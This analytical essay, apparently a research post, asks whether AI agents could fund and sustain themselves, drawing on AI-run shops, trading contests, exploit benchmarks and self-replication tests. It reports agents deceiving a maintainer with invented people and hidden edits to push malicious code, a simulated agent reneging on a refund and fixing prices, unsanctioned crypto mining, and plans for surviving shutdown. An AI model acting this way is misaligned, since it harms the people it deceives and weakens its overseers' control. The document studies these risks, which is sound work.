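The Stockholm café shows the gap between sales and profit more clearly because its early sales were good. Andon Labs opened it in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000 and put an agent called Mona in charge, running at first on Google's Gemini. Mona set up the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor tables, opened accounts with bakeries and hired two baristas. The café took about $1,068 in its first week, according to Observer. By the second week of May it had taken more than $5,700, or over $200 a day, so daily sales had risen since the first week. The headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) refers to this period.

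Over the same weeks, the café spent most of its money. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), carrying an Associated Press story, reported that less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Much of the money went to one-time set-up costs, but Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona spent some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Mona also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would explode.

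Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the over-ordering on the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. When an old order no longer fits within that limit, Mona forgets it and may order again. On some days Mona forgot to order bread until it was too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), an account of a visit in June, also describes forgotten cinnamon buns and a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked door. Mona told the visitor that profit is like oxygen for the café, but at that point Andon Labs was funding it.

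By autumn, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days Mona's model costs equalled or exceeded the café's revenue, Tuutti (2026) reported on 12 November in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in $100 a day, half the spring average.

Part of the reason may be Mona's decision to stop ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says Mona did this after noticing over the summer that unsold pastries were being thrown away. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. The change ended the waste but also removed many people's reason for coming in. A barista described office workers and families arriving at lunchtime, asking for food and leaving.

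Andon Labs is careful elsewhere to distinguish sales from profits. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports "$14,000+ total sales (not profits)" for the company's seven real vending machines.

### Simulated shops, freelance work and trading

Two shops are a small sample, and both pay rent and are in trades where an AI has few advantages. Researchers have also built tests that cover many models, or kinds of work that an agent could do entirely on a computer.

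Vending-Bench, another Andon Labs project, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current edition, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees, haggles with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and handles late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end, averaged over five runs. Every model gets the same simulation, so their results can be compared, which the real shop doesn't allow.

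Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That score isn't directly comparable with the others, because three models ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other, but the results still suggest that models are improving.

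It is less clear whether a score of several thousand dollars would be a surplus. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output (tokens are the short pieces of text AI companies charge by), and that the agent's instructions give a price of $100 per million tokens. At that price, a run would cost $6,000 to $10,000. If the simulation deducts this charge from the agent's account, the scores already account for the cost of a very expensive model, and they are impressive. If the price is in the instructions only to make the agent economical, Claude Sonnet 4.6's final balance of $7,204 could be a loss once the cost of running the model is subtracted. The simulation also leaves out shop rent and wages, which were the two largest costs on Union Street.

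Sonnet 4.6, the model behind Luna, topped the scores listed in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, but it lost money in many different ways when it ran a real shop in San Francisco. This is a good reason not to treat a simulated balance as a forecast of a real one. A vending machine has a few slots to fill and customers who want a drink, whereas Luna had to decide what kind of shop a neighbourhood might want, and seems to have got that wrong.

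Some of the simulated profit also came from conduct that would be risky outside a simulation. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay it, reasoning that every dollar matters. It also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. According to etailment, Lukas Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. An agent that did this with real money might keep less of the profit, because customers can ask their bank to reverse a charge and competitors can complain to the authorities.

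The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025, comes closer to the work a self-funding agent might look for. It gives an agent the brief and files from projects that clients paid freelancers to do, such as design, animation, data analysis and architecture, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That agent is now more than a year old, so the figure is only a starting point for judging current agents.

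It is still useful for seeing how success rates and running costs fit together. Let p be the chance that a client accepts the work, v the fee, and c the cost of an attempt. The agent covers its costs on average if

p × v > c

At a success rate of 2.5%, an agent attempting $200 jobs makes a profit only if its average cost per attempt is below $5. That would buy five hours of work from an agent that costs a dollar an hour. At a success rate of 20%, the limit rises to $40. An agent that fails most of the time might therefore still cover its costs if each attempt is cheap enough. But the index supplies the projects, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, persuade them, handle revisions and collect payment, and few clients would hire someone with 39 rejections for every acceptance. The success rate doesn't measure those tasks or the cost of the agent's attempts.

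An agent that trades doesn't need clients. In autumn 2025, Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each got $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two and a half weeks. Two made a profit. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max did best, gaining about 22%, while GPT-5 lost more than 60%. Each model had only one account, and borrowed money magnified every gain and loss, so the results could easily be due to luck. Six traders choosing at random would probably have produced a winner too. The account balances also didn't include the cost of running the models, which Nof1 paid.

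Even for an agent that could trade well, trading would be a poor first source of income and would work much better once the agent had a lot of capital. An agent that costs a dollar an hour to run would need $87,600 in capital to cover that from a 10% annual return. With $10,000, it would need to make 88% every year just to keep itself running.

### Whether cheaper models would close the gap

These losses may be temporary. Models keep getting cheaper, so an agent that loses money today might make some next year by doing exactly the same things. Qu and colleagues make a version of this argument when they point to falling costs.

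Andon Market would still have lost money if Anthropic had let Luna use its model for free. The loss in the table would have fallen from about $82,200 to $62,200, and the sales needed to break even would have dropped from nine times the actual level to about seven. Most of the shop's costs are for floor space and staff, which don't get cheaper when models do.

An agent that works entirely online pays no rent, and the model may be nearly its whole cost. If the price of its model had halved, Benavides's blogging agent would have kept about $116 from its good week instead of $32. Its owner may not have to wait for prices to fall, because cheaper models that are nearly as good are already available. Hadley Wickham, a data scientist, writes that he keeps using Kimi K3 because it is such good value, even though he finds Claude Opus 5.5 a bit smarter. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and many companies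 rent it out.

Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, thinks people are mostly wrong to suspect that AI companies are subsidising these prices with investors' money. If the suspicion were right, part of any surplus that agents earn now would come from investors and would disappear when prices went up. Wickham looks at Kimi K3 partly because it has so many sellers. A company that rents out someone else's free model has less reason to sell at a loss than a company trying to lock in customers for its own.

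The bigger problem for the reply is competition. When the price of running a blogging agent halves, it halves for everyone, so more people run them and publish more posts for the same readers and advertisers. Competition usually erodes easy profits in this way. An early agent, or one with an unusual niche, could do well for a while, and an agent that only needs to cover its costs can keep running on margins too small to interest a company.

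Better models are more likely than cheaper ones to make these agents profitable. Many of Luna's and Mona's mistakes came from forgetting things, such as an order or a policy, and a later model could plausibly make fewer of them. Anthropic also improved the agent's tools in Project Vend's office shop, which did return to profit, so some of the gains may not require a better model. Backlund told Observer that the company will try new models in Luna as they come out.

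The café offers an early and discouraging test. According to Kenh14, Andon Labs moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, hoping the café would run more smoothly over the winter, but in November the display cabinet was still empty. One café and one change of model are limited evidence, particularly as the new model may have inherited the old one's notes and decisions. But remembering the last order wouldn't have been enough to keep pastries in stock, because Mona also needed to infer that lunch customers would want food.

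## How large the sums are and where they came from

Andon Market took in about $20,000 in five months. An AI that wanted to rent 1,000 processors for a year would need roughly $17.5 million, or 875 times as much. Better management might end the shop's losses, but one gift shop couldn't sell enough to close a gap of that size.

The largest sum in the record belongs to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that doesn't run a shop. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) dates its first million dollars to 20 October 2024, when it held about 1.93 million units of GOAT, a cryptocurrency whose price had just reached $0.52. Within days, its holding of another coin in the same wallet had a listed value of more than $7 million, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* (2024).

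The table lists the main sums by size, alongside what the scenarios would cost at an assumed one dollar an hour per agent and two dollars an hour per processor.

| Amount | What it is | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | A blogging agent's takings in one good week | Online earnings |
| $2,200 | Qwen3 Max's gain in the Alpha Arena contest | Trading with the organiser's $10,000 |
| $5,700 | The Stockholm café's takings in its first weeks | Sales |
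| $8,760 | Needed to run one agent for a year | |
| $20,000 | Andon Market's takings in five months | Sales |
| $50,000 | Bitcoin sent to Truth Terminal | Grant from one investor |
| $100,000 | Andon Market's opening budget | Grant from its sponsor |
| $1 million | Truth Terminal's GOAT on 20 October 2024 | Gift, multiplied by speculation |
| $7 million | Truth Terminal's largest holding a few days later | Gift, multiplied by speculation |
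| $17.5 million | Needed to rent 1,000 processors for a year | |
| $876 million | Needed to run 100,000 agents for a year | |

Some of these sums are one-time receipts and others are yearly costs, so the table is only good for comparing orders of magnitude. No sum that an agent took in by selling or trading exceeds $20,000, and all the larger sums on record were gifts or grants.

The sums already on record are large enough for a self-funding agent. A million dollars would run an agent for 114 years at a dollar an hour. The other two scenarios need much more. Renting the processors would cost two and a half times Truth Terminal's $7 million holding, and running the population would cost 125 times that holding. Those multiples assume that the $7 million was real money, which is doubtful.

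### How Truth Terminal got its money

Truth Terminal began as an art project. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, had left two Claude models talking to each other without supervision. The models kept writing about Goatse, a notoriously disgusting image from the early internet, and made up a mock religion about it. Ayrey then trained an openly available model, Llama 70b, on his own conversations with Claude and gave the resulting model an account on X. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes its autonomy as limited. It could write anything, but Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to.

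Truth Terminal's account had a few dozen followers at first. Burt Helm reports in The Information that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen found it in the summer of 2024, joked with it and flattered it. The account had been posting that it wanted its own servers and a laboratory in a forest, among other things. On 9 July Andreessen sent about $50,000 in Bitcoin.

*Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, a Spanish-language news feature from MDZ, reports that the chatbot made up a wallet address when Andreessen asked for one. Any money he sent there would have been lost. Ayrey noticed, created a real wallet and corrected the post. The feature also reports that the first expense was a $1,000 payment to Ayrey for access to an image generator.

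It's hard to say who received the grant. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, and that both men were playing along with a good story. That probably describes the transaction correctly. But Andreessen wouldn't have made the gift if he hadn't enjoyed the posts the language model wrote and wanted more of them.

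The much larger sum came from a memecoin. In October, someone whose identity is still unclear created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a coin. Another user asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address on Solana, the blockchain that GOAT runs on. The chatbot gave one, received 1.93 million coins and promoted GOAT to its followers. Ayrey said that neither he nor the chatbot had created the coin, contrary to a viral story that the AI had launched it with Andreessen's money.

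GOAT's price rose from almost nothing to $0.85 in about two weeks, then peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*. At that price, Truth Terminal's original coins were worth about $2.6 million. Lazar reports that during the rise, the price plunged when someone saw a spelling mistake in one of the posts and concluded that a human must have written it. Buyers evidently cared a great deal at that point about whether the author was an AI.

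Other people started sending coins too, and the wallet soon held more than 300 kinds, most of them without real value. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard. People were watching it, so anyone with a coin to promote could send some there to get its name seen, which makes many of the "donations" look more like very cheap advertising.

The $7 million holding was in a coin named SCOOP. Fans searched the logs of the original Claude conversations and found a passage proposing a coin with half its supply reserved for its creator. They made the coin and sent half the supply to Truth Terminal. That holding was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

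MDZ puts the chatbot's total gains at $66 million. The GOAT gift was worth only $2.6 million at its peak, so if MDZ's figure is roughly right, nearly all of the gains must have been the paper value of other donated coins.

Truth Terminal couldn't spend any of this by itself because it had no power to sign transactions. Ayrey acted for it after consulting it, and he could also change its code or switch it off. Of the five measures, this case scores highest on scale and close to zero on independence.

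Ayrey later set up a foundation to manage the project. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* calls the foundation a short-term arrangement, with the aim of eventually making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. In January 2025 Ayrey and the chatbot's finance committee accepted an anonymous offer for part of the chatbot's holding of FARTCOIN, another memecoin, and spent some of the proceeds on more GOAT.

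That was probably a bad investment. In August 2026, CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* valued all the GOAT in existence at about $14 million, with the price 99% below its peak. The original 1.93 million coins would now be worth about $27,000, which is less than Andreessen's gift but would still pay for three years of an agent that costs a dollar an hour.

### What the coins would have fetched

News reports usually value a crypto holding by multiplying the number of coins by the latest price. But that price comes from the latest trade, which may have involved only a few hundred dollars. Selling a lot of coins at once pushes the price down during the sale.

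We can estimate the size of this effect. Many crypto exchanges have no human buyer waiting on the other side of a trade. People trade with a pool that contains both coins and dollars (or something close to dollars), and a simple rule sets the price. If the pool contains X coins and Y dollars, every trade must leave X × Y unchanged, ignoring fees. Someone who adds q coins to the pool can therefore take out

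Y × q / (X + q)

dollars. At the listed price of Y/X, the same coins have a paper value of V = q × Y/X. Substituting this into the first expression gives

proceeds = V / (1 + V/Y)

A seller gets nearly the full paper value of their coins if that value is far less than the dollars in the pool. If the two amounts are equal, the seller gets half. No seller can take out more dollars than the pool holds, however high the paper value of their coins.

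CoinMarketCap's figures for April 2026 give GOAT a total value of $18.85 million, with tradable liquidity equal to 7.64% of that, or about $1.44 million. If all of that liquidity were in a single pool, half of it in dollars, a person who owned half of all GOAT would have $9.4 million on paper but could sell it for only about $670,000, or 7% of its paper value.

Truth Terminal's original GOAT holding was only 0.2% of the supply, so the same calculation gives a much better 95 cents on the dollar. Lazar also thought in October 2024 that the chatbot could probably sell its GOAT for a good part of the listed value. The usual complaint that these fortunes were imaginary is therefore too strong for GOAT. It is about right for SCOOP, because the chatbot owned half of the coins, and at seven cents on the dollar its $7 million holding comes to about $500,000. This is a rough guess, since SCOOP may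 have had more or less liquidity than GOAT.

The formula leaves out the most important factor, how other people react. Truth Terminal's admirers could see every transfer out of its wallet. If the AI that inspired a coin started dumping it, many of them would probably try to sell first. The people managing Truth Terminal's money seem to have worried about this. They sold the FARTCOIN privately, on the condition that the buyer wouldn't resell it in a way that moved the market.

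All of this also happens outside AI. In her newsletter, Molly White describes a company that reported 7.3 billion crypto tokens as worth $703.4 million by multiplying the number of tokens by the market price. Ten weeks later, the company valued the same tokens at about $380 million. White doubts that a forced sale would bring in even that much.

### Whether it could happen again

An accumulation scenario can't depend on an event that happens only once, and Truth Terminal's luck may have been such an event. It was famous as the first AI millionaire, which no other AI can be. Lazar mentions another AI account on X, Fi, that had a coin launched in its honour shortly before GOAT. That coin didn't take off, and few people remember it.

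The enthusiasm spread well beyond one chatbot. Fortune's *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy* (2024) reports that Solana's own currency rose 19% in a week and that the blockchain's daily users reached a record of almost 9 million. Another coin, ai16z, later renamed ElizaOS, launched that month, attached to what its promoters presented as an investment fund run by an AI. By 2 January 2025 its total value had passed $2.6 billion, nearly twice GOAT's peak value.

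ElizaOS later fared worse than GOAT. A lawsuit filed in April 2026 alleged that its founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders had actually controlled the fund. Cryptoast's *ElizaOS* (2026) reports that the company settled by giving up all its remaining money, and that Walters declared the coin completely dead in August. The settlement doesn't prove the allegation, and Walters called the demand ridiculous. But if people made the fund's decisions, it is a poor precedent for a rich AI.

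A defender of the argument from precedent might reply that memecoin buyers want something new each time, and that AI will keep supplying material. The defender might add that agents could support themselves for a while even if nearly every attempt failed. If 1,000 agents each tried to become internet celebrities and one received $1 million that it could actually spend, the average would be $1,000 per agent. Shared equally, that would run them all for about six weeks at a dollar an hour each.

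This reply is weak because funny chatbots would lose their novelty as they became common, and more agents competing for attention would lower each one's chances. The $1 million in the example already assumes a success nearly as large as the most famous one on record. It seems likely that some AI account will get rich from donated coins again, but much less likely that an agent could plan on it.

### How many doublings it would take

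Suppose a gift gives an agent $10,000 to start with, and it wants $1 billion. It has to multiply its money by 100,000. The number of doublings, n, satisfies

2^n = 100,000, so n = log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6

That rounds up to 17 doublings, which would take the agent about 17 months at one doubling a month, or a little over eight years at one every six months. Going from $10,000 to $17.5 million takes about 11 doublings, so an agent that got that far would be about two-thirds of the way to a billion, if it could keep up the pace.

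| Time to double | Equivalent yearly growth | From $10,000 to $17.5 million | From $10,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4,096-fold | 11 months | 17 months |
| Six months | 4-fold | 5.4 years | 8.3 years |
| 7.3 years (a 10% yearly return) | 1.1-fold | 78 years | 121 years |

Even the middle row requires extraordinary growth. The agent's money would have to double every six months, which is 300% growth a year, for eight years in a row. A few investors and start-ups grow this fast for a while from a small base, but it becomes much harder as the sum grows, because most opportunities have a maximum size. A niche that can turn $10,000 into $20,000 may be too small to absorb $10 million. In the GOAT market in April 2026, for example, nobody could have taken out more than the dollars that other people had put in.

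Running costs, by contrast, weigh most on an agent with little capital. Compounding would therefore be hardest when the agent has either very little capital or a great deal of it.

Qwen3 Max gained 22% in Alpha Arena. If it had repeated that gain every two and a half weeks, its money would have doubled about every nine weeks, and $10,000 would have become $1 billion in just under three years. One good result is very little evidence that a trader can avoid large losses for that long. GPT-5 lost more than 60% in the same contest, and an agent that lost 60% once would need five consecutive gains of 22% to get back to where it started.

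The price of the memecoin GOAT rose from a low of $0.0000195 on 10 October 2024 to its high of $1.36 on 17 November, according to CoinMarketCap. That is about 16 doublings in 38 days, nearly as many as an agent would need to turn $10,000 into a billion dollars.

Nobody could have turned $10,000 into a billion dollars this way, though. At the lowest price, all the GOAT in existence was worth about $19,500, so an agent with $10,000 would have had to buy half of it, which would have raised the price immediately. It would also have had to sell far more of the coin than the market could absorb. Truth Terminal itself received a gift that rose and then fell in price, and did not make a series of investments.

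Compounding means reinvesting each month's gain to produce the next. No agent in the record has done this through even three or four doublings. Andon Market's balance has been falling since it opened, and the café's daily sales have fallen too. Project Vend's office shop returned to profit, which compounding would require first, but one profitable shop is still far from a thousandfold increase.

This is the best evidence so far for the argument from failure. It applies to agents that get rich by trading or selling.

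### Stealing instead of earning

Most people who worry about a rogue AI imagine it stealing money, not earning it from a shop. If they're right, the accounts of shops like Andon Market are not relevant. A thief also doesn't need to compound its money, because one large theft can replace many doublings. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from users of Balancer, a crypto trading service, which is enough to rent 1,000 processors for almost seven years.

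In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tried to measure how much agents could steal in this way. They tested ten models on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money without a person approving each payment. A flaw in such a program can let a stranger take the money, so each successful attack has a monetary value. The researchers worked only on simulated copies of the blockchains, so no real money was at risk.

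The test used 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Agents had one hour per contract to find a flaw and write a working attack. Together, the models successfully attacked 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

Some models' training data might have included accounts of these thefts, so the researchers also tested the models on contracts that thieves robbed after that data ended. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) together succeeded on 19 of these, or about 56%, for a total of at most $4.6 million. Two contracts supplied 92% of that total. The amount an attack brought in depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on the attack's difficulty.

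Both figures are limited by the fact that the agents were tested only on contracts that somebody had already stolen from, so they knew each one had a flaw. A real thief also has to search through thousands of sound contracts and pay for each search. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can't measure profit.

In another test, agents based on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

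The break-even condition for freelance work applies here too. The agent succeeded about once in 1,425 attempts, and the average theft brought in $1,847, so an attempt earned about $1.30 on average, slightly more than the $1.22 it cost. An agent would have to repeat the whole exercise 40 times to pay for one year of operation at a dollar an hour. The exercise covered 2,849 contracts, which were all that remained after the researchers filtered six months of new contracts on a major blockchain.

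Competition would also reduce the profit. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000. In the other case, an anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners.

However, the costs are likely to fall. Across four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about 70%. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, the $218 profit would rise to about $2,650. Better models would also find flaws that GPT-5 missed, and a more selective search would waste less money on sound contracts.

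The agents have improved. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports an updated test from May 2026, which used 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, successfully attacked all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money. The next-best model took about $20 million.

That $35 million isn't directly comparable with the earlier $4.6 million because the new targets were richer, averaging nearly $3 million each, while the 19 in the earlier result averaged about $240,000. A fairer comparison tests models on the same contracts. Cheng and colleagues calculate that, on this basis, simulated takings have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, faster than in the earlier study. They don't report what the attacks cost to run.

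The doubling time of 0.7 months describes how much more each new model can take from a fixed list of targets. This is different from the growth arithmetic above, and no agent's savings are growing at that rate. The doubling also can't continue for long on the same list. Mythos Preview had already succeeded on every contract, so a better model could only add to the total by taking more from each one.

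The simulations in the 2025 study also made theft easier by starting each agent with a million coins of the blockchain's main currency, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the attacks may have needed very little of this, and real thieves can sometimes borrow what they need. But an agent with $10,000 might not be able to carry out every attack that worked in the simulation.

The objection is still a good one despite these qualifications. The May 2026 result suggests that a strong model could take tens of millions of dollars if it reached the right contracts before anyone fixed or robbed them. That would be enough to buy the processors in a funded bid for power. The search test, the only one that included the cost of finding targets, produced almost no profit, but it used GPT-5, which is now an old model. The most useful experiment not yet done would be to repeat that search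 with a model like Mythos Preview.

Developers can use the same agents to check their contracts before launching them, and Xiao and colleagues released their test partly for this purpose. If most developers did this, easy targets would become rarer, though many contracts that nobody maintains would remain.

### What agents did without permission in 2026

Premise P3 of the argument from precedent requires both a motive and an opportunity to accumulate money, so the ability to steal is not enough to establish it. Cryptocurrency supplies some of the opportunity. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers that could come from combining cryptocurrency and AI. They also conclude that the combination is still at a very early stage and that researchers need to work out which threats are realistic.

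The shops aren't enough to determine the agents' motives. Better evidence would come from agents that were given some other task and went beyond their instructions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found several agents doing this.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability on a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models, giving the agents access to the real internet and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

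The worst of them came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged real people and left accounts for other agents to use, and some did. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

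In all the actions AISI describes, the agents were trying to solve the puzzle they had been given, not to get money. AISI attributes their conduct mainly to persistence on a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were real.

The agents had internet access, strong hacking skills and no filters, yet they didn't go looking for a wallet. This is only weak evidence against P3, because money would hardly have helped them. According to the instrumental argument, an agent will gather whatever makes success more likely. In this case that meant accounts, false identities and other people's trust, all of which the agents gathered. They also seem to have given little weight to the trouble they caused, and under that condition Bostrom's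 paperclip maker never has a reason to stop checking.

The incident supports the general claim behind P3 better than the specific claim about money. AISI groups it with recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents also exceeded their authority. A more direct test of the claim about money would be to give agents a long task that a few hundred dollars would make much easier, leave some money within reach, and count how many take it.

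At least one agent has reportedly turned to cryptocurrency without being told to. Developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that ROME, an agent they were training, had diverted some of its training processors to mining, which means doing calculations that a blockchain rewards with new coins, although its tasks didn't call for this. This is closer to the accumulation scenario than anything AISI found, because mining produces money and not just a solution to the task. But mining on the developer's processors spends the developer's money. To accumulate anything, the agent would also have to keep the coins somewhere the developer couldn't reach and later use them to pay for something.

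## Staying in operation without a sponsor

An agent can't use money once it has stopped running. Persistence is the ability to keep operating after losing a sponsor, host or account, which is different from running for a long time. Luna may run for all three years of its shop's lease because Andon Labs keeps paying, but that wouldn't show what Luna would do if the payments stopped. An agent that lost its server after a month and got itself running on another would have shown more persistence.

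It also matters who replaces what the agent has lost. Sami is one of six agents in OpenLife, a Japanese research project on whether AI agents can keep themselves alive. According to sami openlife's *Week 1* (2026), a post in the agent's own voice, GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, banned Sami's account on the agent's seventh day. Within hours, one human collaborator had set up a replacement for GitHub and another had given Sami its own server. Sami kept working, but only because people on the project repaired the damage. Sami would have given better evidence of persistence if it had found the replacements itself, even by persuading a stranger to pay for them.

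### What survives

Someone who claims that an AI "survived" a shutdown could be talking about its money, a running copy, a line of copies, or its goal.

Money is the easiest resource for an agent to keep without a sponsor. Coins stay on a blockchain whether or not the agent that owns them is running, and Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage. But if the only copy of the private key was on the agent's server and that server is lost, nobody will ever be able to spend the coins.

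A running copy of an agent ends when the owner of its machine switches it off, but a line of copies can outlive all its original members as long as new copies appear faster than people remove them.

A goal or persona can also pass from one model to another. Language models don't retain information from earlier sessions on their own, so each OpenLife agent keeps a few text files about its identity and how it should act. Software feeds these files to the model whenever the agent wakes up. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the files as independent of any particular model. At the Stockholm café, Mona likewise kept its name and job when Andon Labs switched it from a Google model to an OpenAI model.

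An agent can keep its persona but lose its goal. In its first week, Sami installed software to manage its files, and the software immediately overwrote its working notes with a summary. Sami wrote that this had "compressed away my intentions". OpenLife's agents also edit the files that describe them, so after a year of small changes an agent could have the same name but a different goal.

In an accumulation scenario, the goal has to survive together with access to the money. If a thousand copies of a model survive but each follows a different user's instructions, the original agent hasn't persisted in the relevant sense. A few pages describing the goal could survive almost anywhere, for example as an email attachment, but they do nothing until someone runs them.

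### A million dollars and a closed account

Suppose an agent has $1 million in a crypto wallet but runs on a single rented server. If the hosting company closes the account, the agent stops running and can't use the money to rent another server, so whatever will restore it must already be in place.

An agent whose server is closed needs a copy of its private key stored elsewhere, or it loses the million dollars too. Each extra copy also gives a thief another place to find the key.

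Something also has to start a replacement. This could be a second copy of the agent already running elsewhere, or a small program at another company that launches a new copy when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. That program needs its own account, which someone has to keep paying for. It also has to distinguish a dead agent from a slow connection, because launching a copy while the original is still running would leave two agents with the same key spending the same money.

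A replacement copy of the agent needs a recent backup of its memory. If the last backup is a month old, the copy will have no record of any customer, debt or password from the past month.

An agent without a sponsor needs a company that will accept it as a customer, which may involve identity checks. Qu and colleagues point to new cloud services that take cryptocurrency, but the agent would have to find one and open an account before it needed the service.

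Finally, the replacement needs a language model. If the agent uses Claude or GPT, the model's developer can cut off the agent's access no matter how many servers it has. An openly available model is safer because many companies sell access to the same one. The agent could also run the model itself, but then its spare server would need expensive processors.

Apart from those processors, none of this costs much. An agent with $5,000 that had made and tested these arrangements would probably outlast an agent with $1 million that hadn't. The larger sum would help mainly if the agent had to move many times or paid a person to restart it. Paying a person may be the simplest plan, but a person who can restart the agent and knows its key can also take its money.

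OpenLife's agents have designed something along these lines, which they call the Escape Pod protocol. If an agent's host seems to have failed, the other agents must agree that it has before an encrypted copy may start elsewhere, which reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm. Masumori and colleagues report no case of an agent using the protocol, though, and the agents who would confirm the failure all depend on the same researchers for money. If the researchers stopped paying, those agents would stop too and couldn't help the others.

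### Can models copy themselves?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills this scenario requires with RepliBench, a set of tasks that are simplified versions of steps such as buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access to those machines.

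Obtaining money was one of the easier parts, even though the shops have had so much trouble with it. This is probably because a model can pass a simplified test of getting money without being able to earn enough to keep running.

AISI warned that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A high average score can hide how hard that is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting money, an 80% chance of getting a server, a 40% chance of copying itself there and a 30% chance of keeping its access. Its average score is 60%, but its chance of completing all four steps in one attempt is

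0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 9%

An agent that could retry its failures would do better than this, unless a failure alerted someone. These percentages are invented for illustration, but they follow the pattern of AISI's results, with the early steps easier than the late ones. At the time, AISI also had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

AISI's 2025 scores are now more than a year old and probably understate how well current models can copy themselves. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed that some newer models can copy a complete working system onto other computers without human help, in tests on deliberately vulnerable machines. The warning about real conditions still applies, because the test machines had no owner trying to remove the intruder.

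An agent inside an AI company would face such an owner. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the Frontier Risk Report, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published in May 2026. METR concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down, but it expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

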